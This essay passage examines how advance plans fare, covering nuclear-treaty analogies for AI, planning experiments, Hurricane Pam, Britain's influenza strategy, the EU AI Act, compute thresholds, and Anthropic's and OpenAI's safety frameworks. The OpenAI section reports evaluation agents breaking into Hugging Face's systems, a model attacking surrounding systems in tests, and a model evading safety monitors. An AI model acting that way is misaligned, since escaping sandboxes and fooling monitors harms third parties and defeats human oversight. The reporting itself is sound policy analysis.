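Many people who propose AI treaties cite the plans of 1946 or the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hatz records several objections in her review of such comparisons. Unlike nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of military device, AI is useful throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium, and private companies do most AI development. That development is fast and uncertain, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

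Zaidi and Dafoe defend the comparison but mention more differences. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to two cities, whereas the worst harms of AI may not be visible before governments have to act. A country that can reliably retaliate gains little from additional nuclear weapons, but nobody knows of a similar point at which more powerful AI stops being an advantage. They also stress that the episode is a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed, so they recommend studying how people made decisions over just noting that control failed.

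Vermeer thinks a nuclear-style regime might suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes great resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical things that inspectors can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he looks to the rules for genetic engineering instead. Advanced chips are the obvious thing to monitor, and several of the proposals in Hatz's review would treat them roughly as the consultants of 1946 treated uranium. But chips, unlike uranium, become more productive each year, so a limit on them would probably go out of date faster.

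The politics may be harder to plan for than the technology. In a study included in Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan, which Moscow saw as a way to preserve an American lead, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only after both superpowers could destroy each other. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until those powers share some idea of what a stable balance would be. The treaty came 22 years after Baruch's speech. Anyone drafting an AI treaty today has to write technical provisions that could survive a similar delay, or leave them for others to write.

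## Experiments on planning, and emergency plans that met a real emergency

Unlike historians, psychologists can run controlled comparisons, though only on a small scale. They randomly assign some people to imagine an event or plan for it, and compare them with people who did something else. A few governments have also faced a real emergency close to the one they had planned for, which provides another test.

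### Imagined outcomes and detailed stories

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it did not change their predictions of the team's record. Asking students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it made no further difference, so the effect may occur simply because an imagined event comes to mind more easily.

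These studies were small, and one measure showed no effect. Later experiments found that imagining an event repeatedly strengthens the effect, which is a worry for anyone who spends a year writing a scenario. But such a writer also learns about the subject, which Carroll's students did not.

Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. People often judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, which is impossible. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes a test of 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for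 the suspension with an invasion. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the less likely scenario more convincing.

Critics argued that the wording of such questions misled people, and that the error would disappear if researchers asked how many cases out of a hundred fitted each description. Kahneman and one of these critics, Ralph Hertwig, tested this together in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The error persisted with some wordings and not with others. The result seems solid enough to matter for advance plans. Their supporting details often work like the invasion of Poland, in that adding one may make drafters more confident in a plan while making it less likely to fit what happens.

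Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes a related effect among specialists. In exercises, experts on Canada worked through various ways the country might break up or hold together, and afterwards they raised the probabilities of so many outcomes that the total exceeded 100%. Experts who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory were usually better forecasters, but they were also more prone to this error, probably because they found more of the scenarios plausible. Planners can at least check that their own probabilities add up to 100%.

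In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, 240 business students played an executive allocating research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division to fund at first, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. They then saw how that division had performed and split another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had failed gave the failing division about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave the division chosen at first between $8 million and $10 million. A meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues (2012) also linked responsibility for the first decision to further spending.

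The first three findings suggest that drafters will overestimate the earlier formula's p, the chance that their plan fits. If they think p is 30% when it is really 10%, they will expect a net value of +4.9 from a plan that is easy to drop, but the true figure will be −1.7. Staw's result bears on q, the chance that officials follow a plan that doesn't fit. It is less discouraging than it looks, because the students who inherited somebody else's choice were much more willing to abandon it, and officials who receive an advance plan have often had no part in writing it. In Iraq, Bremer had little difficulty dropping the light purge that others had prepared.

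### If-then plans

Psychologists have also tested whether planning helps people do what they intend. An if-then plan, or implementation intention, is a small personal version of a trigger. It links a situation to an action, such as "if I finish breakfast tomorrow, then I will book the appointment". *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests and found an average effect of d = 0.65, where d is the difference between groups measured in standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of those without one.

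Later work found smaller effects. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) examined 642 tests. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, the average effect was 0.36, and 0.27 for behaviour alone. One correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results hardly changed the average, but another reduced it to 0.15. At that size, the average planner does better than only about 56% of non-planners. Research on children shows how much the average depends on which studies are included. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* found an average effect of 0.31, which fell to 0.18 when small studies with unusually large effects were excluded and rose to 0.52 when studies at high risk of bias were excluded.

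Field trials make the range easier to see.

| Behaviour | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attending cervical screening | 114 women at an English medical practice | 92% of planners went, against 69% of the others |
| Voting in a primary election | 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania | Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned a planning call and 42.9% among people assigned none |
| Getting a flu vaccine at work | Employees who received a reminder by post | 33.1% went without a planning prompt, and 4.2 percentage points more when asked to write down a date and time |
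| Going to the gym | 877 members | No effect |
| Eating fruit and vegetables | 2,399 adults across 12 comparisons | About a quarter of a portion more a day, by their own account |

The vaccination trial is the most direct test of whether detail makes a plan more effective. The vaccination rate was 1.5 percentage points higher among employees who wrote down only a date than among those with no prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the time of day made the plan work, perhaps because people had to look for a free hour.

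In the gym trial, by contrast, planning did not increase visits. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, asked some members to choose the days and times of their visits for two weeks, and others to record their past exercise. Most members believed planning helps, and those with plans had taken the task seriously. A single act such as a vaccination may be easier to plan than one that people have to repeat. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) combined the diet trials and found that people did change a repeated habit, but only slightly.

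### From individuals to governments

None of these researchers randomly assigned governments to write plans or go without. In most of the experiments, people planned for a goal they already had, could act alone, and had the chance to do so within days or weeks. A government plan may go unused for ten years before it is needed by people who have never read it and who may not share its aims or have the money, staff or legal power to carry it out. A government's plan cannot create trained contact tracers unless somebody also pays for them, just as an if-then plan cannot create an open appointment at a clinic.

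Committees may correct the errors found by Carroll and by Tversky and Kahneman if some members are there to disagree, but may make those errors worse if everyone has worked on the same scenario for months. The experiments provide little evidence about which happens more often.

Two findings about if-then plans seem more likely to apply to governance plans. Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when people rehearsed their plans, which gives some support for emergency exercises. If-then plans also depend on a cue that people will recognise. "If I have time, then I will study" fails because it leaves the hard decision for later, and a rule that applies "when AI becomes dangerous" has the same fault.

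### Hurricane Pam

After Hurricane Georges narrowly missed New Orleans in 1998, local emergency planners began asking for federal money to prepare for a direct hit. It took more than five years to get it. In May 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a contractor, which had less than two months to prepare an exercise about an invented hurricane called Pam. Over five days that July, officials in Baton Rouge worked through the scenario, in which Pam brought winds of 120 miles an hour and 20 inches of rain. According to AlabamaWX's *On This Date in 2004* (2017), the scenario had water coming over the levees and flooding 80% of New Orleans.

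Hurricane Katrina flooded about the same share of the city in August 2005 as in the exercise. But the exercise badly overestimated deaths. Its scenario had 67,000, whereas Katrina killed more than 1,500 people, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). One likely reason is that most residents left before the storm. The scenario also had water pouring over the levees, while much of Katrina's flooding came through collapsed floodwalls. Neither error harmed the plan much, because rescuers needed boats, shelters and doctors in either case. The estimate that 200,000 to 300,000 people would need evacuating after the storm was probably also too high, but the planners had correctly identified the task that would overwhelm the authorities.

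The planners never finished their work. According to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate committee, told a hearing on the exercise that the states had wanted to practise an evacuation from a storm that breached the levees. FEMA then cut the funding, so they simulated a weaker storm and left out the evacuation. Officials postponed a follow-up session until July 2005, a month before Katrina, and produced no further planning documents in time.

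State and local officials said they used some of the draft's ideas anyway, and that these reduced the damage. For example, the draft called for temporary medical stations outside the flooded area, and doctors opened them at two Louisiana universities. Under the draft, rescuers would also take people first to the nearest dry ground, where buses would collect them. Rescuers did so, but nobody had arranged the hundreds of buses needed, and thousands of people waited for days at the Superdome stadium and on stretches of raised motorway.

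The draft therefore detailed what people should do but was vague about who would supply the means. The preparations for Iraq had a similar gap, when a proposal called for 5,000 police advisers but there was no one to hire them. The Senate committee concluded in *Hurricane Katrina* that Pam had put officials at every level on notice, and that Louisiana should have considered making up the missing federal money itself. In the US Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-403*, Collins said that a country that handles a hurricane badly should doubt its readiness for a terrorist attack, because a hurricane is predictable and visible for days in advance.

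### Britain's plan for influenza

Louisiana had only half a plan for the disaster it faced, while Britain had a complete plan for a slightly different disaster from its own. The Department of Health's Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy, dated 10 November 2011, asked officials to prepare for a virus that could make up to half the population ill and kill up to 2.5% of those who fell ill. The department thought that nobody could stop such a virus from spreading, and that trying would waste resources. The government would instead treat the sick with antiviral drugs, buy a vaccine when one became available, and keep ordinary life going as far as possible.

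These choices made sense for influenza. A person with flu typically infects others within two or three days, before anyone can trace and isolate them. The coronavirus that reached Britain in January 2020 spread more slowly, so tracing and quarantine had a better chance of working. No antiviral drug was known to work against it, and the first vaccine was eleven months away. The strategy mentioned that officials could adapt it to another disease, such as SARS (an earlier coronavirus), but gave little guidance on how.

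The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) found that the government's pandemic strategy was out of date and hard to adapt, and that the government virtually abandoned it when the pandemic arrived. When writing it, the government had thought too little about preventing infection, whether a response would be proportionate, and how the response would affect the economy and society. The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* summed this up as preparing for the "wrong pandemic". The NHS Providers (2024) briefing on the report also lists a flawed approach to assessing risk and a confusing number of institutions as causes. In its 2017 public list of national risks, the government said that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people.

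In February 2016, officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and found that contact tracing and quarantine needed work, but little changed as a result. On 18 February 2020, the government's scientific advisers noted that the public health agency could cope with about five new cases a week, which meant isolating some 800 contacts. The government stopped general testing and tracing in the community on 12 March. On 23 March it ordered a national lockdown, for which it had no plan.

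Ministers abandoned the strategy easily, which by the earlier argument should have limited the harm. But they could not create in a few weeks the laboratory and contact-tracing capacity that the strategy had implied they would never need. The formula does not account for this form of lock-in, in which officials drop a plan but are still short of what it left out.

The Inquiry had the advantage of hindsight. Influenza had caused every large pandemic of the previous hundred years apart from HIV, so putting it first was reasonable, and a government that had prepared only for a coronavirus might have faced flu. The more avoidable mistake was to organise the plan around one virus. The plan could have set out different measures depending on how a disease spreads, how quickly, and whether people pass it on before they feel ill. SWNCC 228 had dealt with the future of Japan's throne in much this way.

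### Preparedness scores and Covid-19 deaths

The British case might be unusual, so comparing countries should help. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both had high death rates in 2020. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) compared deaths per million with the index and with a second measure of preparedness. The correlations were weak, at 0.31 and 0.37, and countries rated better prepared tended to have more deaths. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (2020) also found that the index performed poorly for the rich countries of the OECD. By 2022, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most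 published tests had found that the index failed to predict how countries fared.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the result changed as the pandemic went on in the United Kingdom and the larger countries of the European Union. Early on, better prepared countries had more deaths per person (a correlation of +0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was negative by July 2021 (−0.55). Much of the early pattern may have been due to chance in where the virus arrived first. Western Europe has high preparedness scores and many international travellers, and several eastern countries that largely escaped the first wave suffered badly in the second.

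Undercounting was another problem, because a country with few tests and poor death records will report few deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrected for this when comparing deaths in the first 300 days. In the reported figures, each 10% rise in the index was associated with 3% more deaths. After adjustment for missing data, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after further adjustment for the population's age, with 10% fewer. Only the last figure comes close to ruling out chance, with a range from no effect to about a fifth fewer deaths. The link was stronger in the first 100 days, at 16% fewer deaths, which fits the idea that preparation helps most while a government is still improvising.

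These reanalyses overturn the claim that preparedness was useless, but they do not show how many lives it saved. Prepared countries also tend to be rich and well governed. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries and found that trust in government and in other people was more clearly linked to lower infection rates than preparedness scores were. The scores also measure capacity, such as laboratories and trained staff, far more than the content of plans, so they provide almost no evidence on whether a detailed plan works better than a loose one. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, a later paper, has the additional weakness of measuring pre-pandemic preparedness with the 2021 edition of the index, which came out nearly two years into the pandemic.

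### What carried over

Even in Britain, where the strategy failed, a good deal of the preparation for influenza proved useful in 2020.

| Preparation | What helped | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | Masks, gloves and other protective equipment | Antiviral drugs had no use, and there were no gowns |
| Staff and models | Disease modellers who already advised the government, and a simulation of influenza that they adapted | Tracing teams were far too small |
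| Data systems | A study of hospital patients, with its ethical approval already in place, which doctors activated in January | No one had prepared for mass testing |
| Legal powers | A draft influenza bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act | Ministers had not worked out when or how to order a lockdown |

The gowns were missing because a purchase that an advisory committee had recommended in June 2019 had not yet gone through. The hospital study is probably the best example of useful detail. Researchers had decided years earlier which samples and records to collect from patients with any severe new infection, and left the name of the disease blank.

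The draft bill supports the earlier argument for writing measures without adopting them. Officials had prepared it after a 2016 influenza exercise, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week of its introduction in March 2020. This speed left members of Parliament little time to examine more than 300 pages. The lockdown in England relied on a different law, a public health act of 1984 that Parliament had amended in 2008 to cover any infection.

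One useful stockpile came from preparations for Britain's exit from the European Union. Officials had mapped the supply of medicines and built up extra stocks in case trade broke down. Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, told the Inquiry that without this work hospitals would have run out of intensive care drugs at the peak of the first wave. He had a motive to defend the preparations, which had taken staff away from pandemic planning. But his claim is plausible, because hospitals need the same sedatives in a trade disruption as in a pandemic.

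Trained people were still useful in a real emergency, much as the officers trained for occupied Germany had been, provided there were enough of them. Emergency legal powers were less reliable. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea changed its law so that regulators could quickly authorise new tests in an emergency. The regulators met manufacturers in late January 2020 and approved the first coronavirus test on 4 February. The same day, the American health secretary declared an emergency that allowed similar authorisations. But under American practice, the declaration also meant that hospital and university laboratories, which normally designed many tests without permission, now needed it. The only authorised test came from the government's disease agency and had a faulty component. The Food and Drug Administration did not relax the rule until 29 February.

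## Advance rules for AI that have since been tested

Lawmakers and AI companies have written rules for AI systems that did not yet exist, and some of those systems have since been built. The European Commission proposed its AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. In 2023 the US government set a reporting threshold that no publicly known model had reached. That same year, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to hold back if their models became too dangerous, and by 2026 they had to interpret those promises.

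### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI systems by their "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider described in the instructions and advertising. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and heavily regulated a list of high-risk ones, including hiring, lending, policing and border control. AI that served as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices also counted as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, a company would have had to document it, manage its risks and make sure that people could oversee it.

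That works well for software that ranks job applicants. A large language model can rank applicants, but it can also write poems and malware, and its developer need not have a particular use in mind. Most duties would have fallen on whichever business turned the model into a hiring tool, even though only the developer knew how the model was made. The drafters had some chance to anticipate this, since OpenAI had offered GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, to selected customers since June 2020.

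European governments had noticed the gap before the release of ChatGPT, which is often credited with exposing it. They discussed general-purpose AI in late 2021, and in May 2022 the French presidency of the EU's Council proposed duties for it. The Council adopted a version on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and left the Commission to fill in the details later. ChatGPT made the subject urgent, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for more specific duties on the developers of large models. France, Germany and Italy tried that November to replace these with codes of conduct, but the final deal in December still included binding duties.

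Under the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and customers. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Lawmakers added these duties to the older ones on hiring and lending, which they largely kept. They could do so because the older duties did not depend on rules for general-purpose models, since a biased hiring tool does the same harm whether or not it is built on a language model.

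Much of the detail is in a code of practice that thirteen independent experts wrote in 2025. According to the AI Futures blog, from the forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, companies that follow the code must write scenarios of how their models could cause severe harm, bring in outside evaluators and forecast when their models will reach the next level of risk. The code requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art" rather than naming a fixed set of tests, so companies have to do more as methods improve. In Kaplow's terms this is a standard, and it won't go out of date as a named test would. But if the leading companies all weakened their practices, the state of the art would fall and the code would require less.

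The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, so it is too early to say whether they work. The blog predicts that they will weaken just as a company gets close to building superhuman AI and they matter most. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its revenue or keep its models off the European market, but such a company may prefer to use its best models internally, and then neither penalty would hurt much. Even so, the safety staff and risk assessments it built up to comply might remain, an example of the familiar argument that planning is more useful than the resulting plan.

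### The postponement of 2026

Lawmakers postponed the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, the oldest part of the Act, before they took effect. The rules were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had expected companies to show compliance by following European technical standards, but the bodies writing those standards missed their deadline. Several governments were also late in naming regulators.

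In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due. The change moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028, but also added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery.

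One can tell obsolescence from delay by asking whether more time would have solved the problem. More time would not have made the 2021 definition of intended purpose fit ChatGPT, so that provision was obsolete before it became law. Only the timetable failed for the high-risk duties, and companies may well be following much the same text by December 2027. In contrast, negotiators rewrote the substance of the seabed mining rules before anybody had used them.

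Politics also played a part in the delay. European companies had lobbied for a pause, and the Commission had become much more worried about competitiveness since 2021. The postponement covers some duties that have little to do with engineering standards, such as the requirement that public bodies assess the effect of a high-risk system on people's rights before using it. If late standards had been the only problem, the Commission could have kept those duties on schedule.

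### Computing power as a trigger

Regulators who want to single out dangerous models would ideally measure danger, but nobody has an agreed test for it. They can measure the computing power used in training. A company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, more computation has usually produced more capable models, and only a few companies can pay for the largest runs. For the most common kind of language model, the number of operations is approximately

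C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training program corrects it.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which implies 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Meta's model on most standard tests. The opening discussion of detail described a hypothetical trigger that failed because developers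 reached the same capability with a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek appears to have done so with slightly less than a tenth, within five months of the Llama 3.1 release.

Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, would take only 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations two years later. The leading companies also keep training larger models, so the threshold covers a growing number of models that are well behind the best. In 2025, the AI Futures blog described 10²⁵ as already too low and reported that the Commission planned to raise it over time. Raising it would exempt the models that lag well behind, but also more models like DeepSeek's.

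A separate problem is that thresholds based on training computation don't count the computation a model uses to answer. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have built models that work through a problem at length before answering, and often do better the longer they work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges that such advances "can unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to produce a million tokens of reasoning, which is one fifty-millionth of the European threshold.

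*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the governor requested after vetoing SB 1047, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It argues that lawmakers should be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. The AI Act partly allows this. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, designate a model below it, or accept a company's argument that a model above it is not dangerous.

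The American version did not last as long. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 the department proposed regular reports, the rule that Winter and Bullock compared to an email every few months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule and before anyone could learn whether the reporting worked. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first publicly known model above 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok 3, which came out four weeks later.

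Although the order is no longer in force, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use its threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the models they cover. The federal government has turned to voluntary measures, such as the White House accord of September 2026. State legislators may have had good reasons for choosing the threshold, but it was also already available, and federal officials had intended it as a stopgap. SB 53 does at least require a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

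### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such policy from a leading AI company. It set out levels of danger and the security and safeguards that a model at each level would need. Anthropic left the safeguards for very advanced systems unspecified and promised to define each new level before it built a model that needed one. This is a sensible answer to Collingridge's complaint that nobody knows enough at the start.

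The levels in the original policy also "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, according to wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and risk reports with provision for outside review. According to *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), by the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

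Anthropic explained that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's main argument, that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

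But an advance commitment is meant to hold even when the company later wants to abandon it. Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen this pressure when it made the promise. In 2025, the AI Futures blog doubted that a company would make a costly pause just because it had once promised to in "an obscure PDF". It also argued that companies write more public-spirited plans while they don't know which policies will benefit them. On that view, the 2023 text deserves more trust than the 2026 one, because by 2026 Anthropic knew much more about what it would lose by pausing.

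Anthropic may still be right that pausing alone would do no good. If so, its mistake was to make the pledge unconditional. It could have promised to stop training if the other leading companies did the same, which would have made its assumption explicit and shown governments what it needed from them. The assumption stayed mostly hidden for 29 months, while outsiders relied on the pledge as a safeguard.

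Other parts of the policy lasted better. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI says that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Anthropic has also kept revising its policy, and its changelog lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them since February of that year. Frequent revision keeps a plan up to date, but anyone who wants to know what the company has promised must first check which version is in force.

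### OpenAI's plan for a critical model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated AI risks from low to critical and described its definitions as speculative. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and would keep developing one only if that risk was high or lower. In a hypothetical scenario in the document, staff forecast that a model in training will pose a critical cybersecurity risk within six months. OpenAI stops training it until safeguards are in place, and outside auditors check them before the model reaches that level.

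In April 2025, OpenAI revised both its definition of a Critical model and its planned response to one. The 2023 definition was a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any system could do. The 2025 framework requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", which lowered the threshold. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a broad goal. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level.

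The first serious trouble came in July 2026, when agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at the time. The framework required some protections for less capable models and mentioned that a model might escape its sandbox (the sealed environment where developers test it). But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discloses that the company had not been monitoring every training and testing run that used tools. After the break-in, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

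The event that had been planned for came on 7 August, with much less notice than in the scenario. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concluded the night before, from tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a coming model called Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let other work continue. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

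OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) classified Astra as the company's first Critical model and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, but limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

The definition of Critical was clearly useful. Both announcements repeat it almost word for word, and the August finding led OpenAI to begin monitoring all use of Astra with tools. The instruction to halt is harder to assess. A reader of the 2025 text would have expected development to stop until OpenAI had specified the Critical standard, but some training of Astra continued throughout August. OpenAI could say that its stricter controls were that standard, and that it stopped whatever fell short of them. American officials in Germany similarly reinterpreted JCS 1067 in 1945 instead of repealing it.

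OpenAI also appears to have missed its own deadline for updating the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's announcement that Astra was Critical still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI had had sixteen months to revise the text and didn't need anyone else's consent to do so.

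The evidence for the safeguards is mixed. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse about one request in twelve, though there are other safeguards behind refusals. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and, when testers told it to, could sometimes evade the monitors that OpenAI relies on as one of its safeguards.

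Outsiders cannot tell whether these results meet the standard, because the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, on the advice of an internal group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, had criticized the sections on safeguards for giving no level of assurance and therefore committing the company to little. A numerical limit, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks, might have become outdated, but it would have let outsiders check the decision.

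In September OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). In November it gave a few approved customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding software weaknesses and working out how to attack them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* says the model helped develop exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI had written the Critical level as a reason to stop, but it had become partly a guide to who may have access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the same month, describes safety reviews before a model moves from one stage to the next and training with no live internet access.

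OpenAI's restraint is hard to credit to the framework. The two-week pause followed a break-in, and the decision on GPT-6.1 followed tests of whether the model was fit for release, so the company might have slowed down in August even without a written threshold.

### How the provisions fared

| Provision | Written | Tested | Outcome | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties based on intended use | April 2021 | 2021–2023 | They did not fit general-purpose models | Amended by adding duties |
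| Start of the high-risk duties | 2024 | 2026 | Standards were late and political support had weakened | Amended |
| 10²⁵ presumption of systemic risk | December 2023 | From December 2024 | A strong model came in well below it | Kept, with a rise planned |
| 10²⁶ reporting rule | October 2023 | January 2025 | A new president revoked the order | Dropped, but states reused the number |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | February 2026 | Competitors had not made comparable commitments | Dropped |
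| OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber model | December 2023, revised April 2025 | August 2026 | OpenAI used it to classify Astra | Kept |
| Halt at Critical until safeguards are specified | April 2025 | August 2026 | OpenAI paused some work and continued the rest | Reinterpreted |
| Update the framework before any model is Critical | April 2025 | September 2026 | OpenAI released Astra, apparently under the old text | Apparently not kept |

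The European Union needed eight months and the agreement of its Parliament and member governments to move two dates, and it nearly ran out of time, whereas Anthropic could drop its pledge by publishing a new document. A promise of restraint should be somewhat hard to abandon, because a company is most tempted to abandon it when it finally applies. Such promises are an exception to the earlier formula, under which a plan is better if officials can easily abandon it, because it may not fit.

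As a compromise, SB 53 lets companies drop safety promises that no longer make sense but requires them to explain why in public. Since January 2026, large AI developers in California have had to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Within 30 days of any material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons.

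## Plans for superintelligence published in 2025 and 2026

Less than three years after OpenAI first defined a critical cyber model, it had a model to apply the definition to. Nobody can test a plan for superintelligence that way yet, but readers can ask what each provision assumes, whether the provisions fit together, and whether officials have begun to use any of them. *AI 2040: Plan A* gives them the most material to examine. The PDF is 90 pages long, and its authors were still correcting the text in late September 2026, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the plan (Hamamoto, 2026).

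### What Plan A proposes

If governments do nothing, AI companies in the scenario fully automate their own research in 2030, and superintelligence follows soon after. In Plan A, the American president proposes an agreement to China in 2029. The two governments don't trust each other, so they begin with crude measures that each can check. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip from 2022), worth about $100 million, declare what they own. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for the chips of every company with more than about 2,800. Analysts can't locate about 1% of chips from sales records. They use satellite images to find half of those, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. Meanwhile, companies stop training new models but keep running old ones, and each side installs devices in the other's data centres to detect new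 training.

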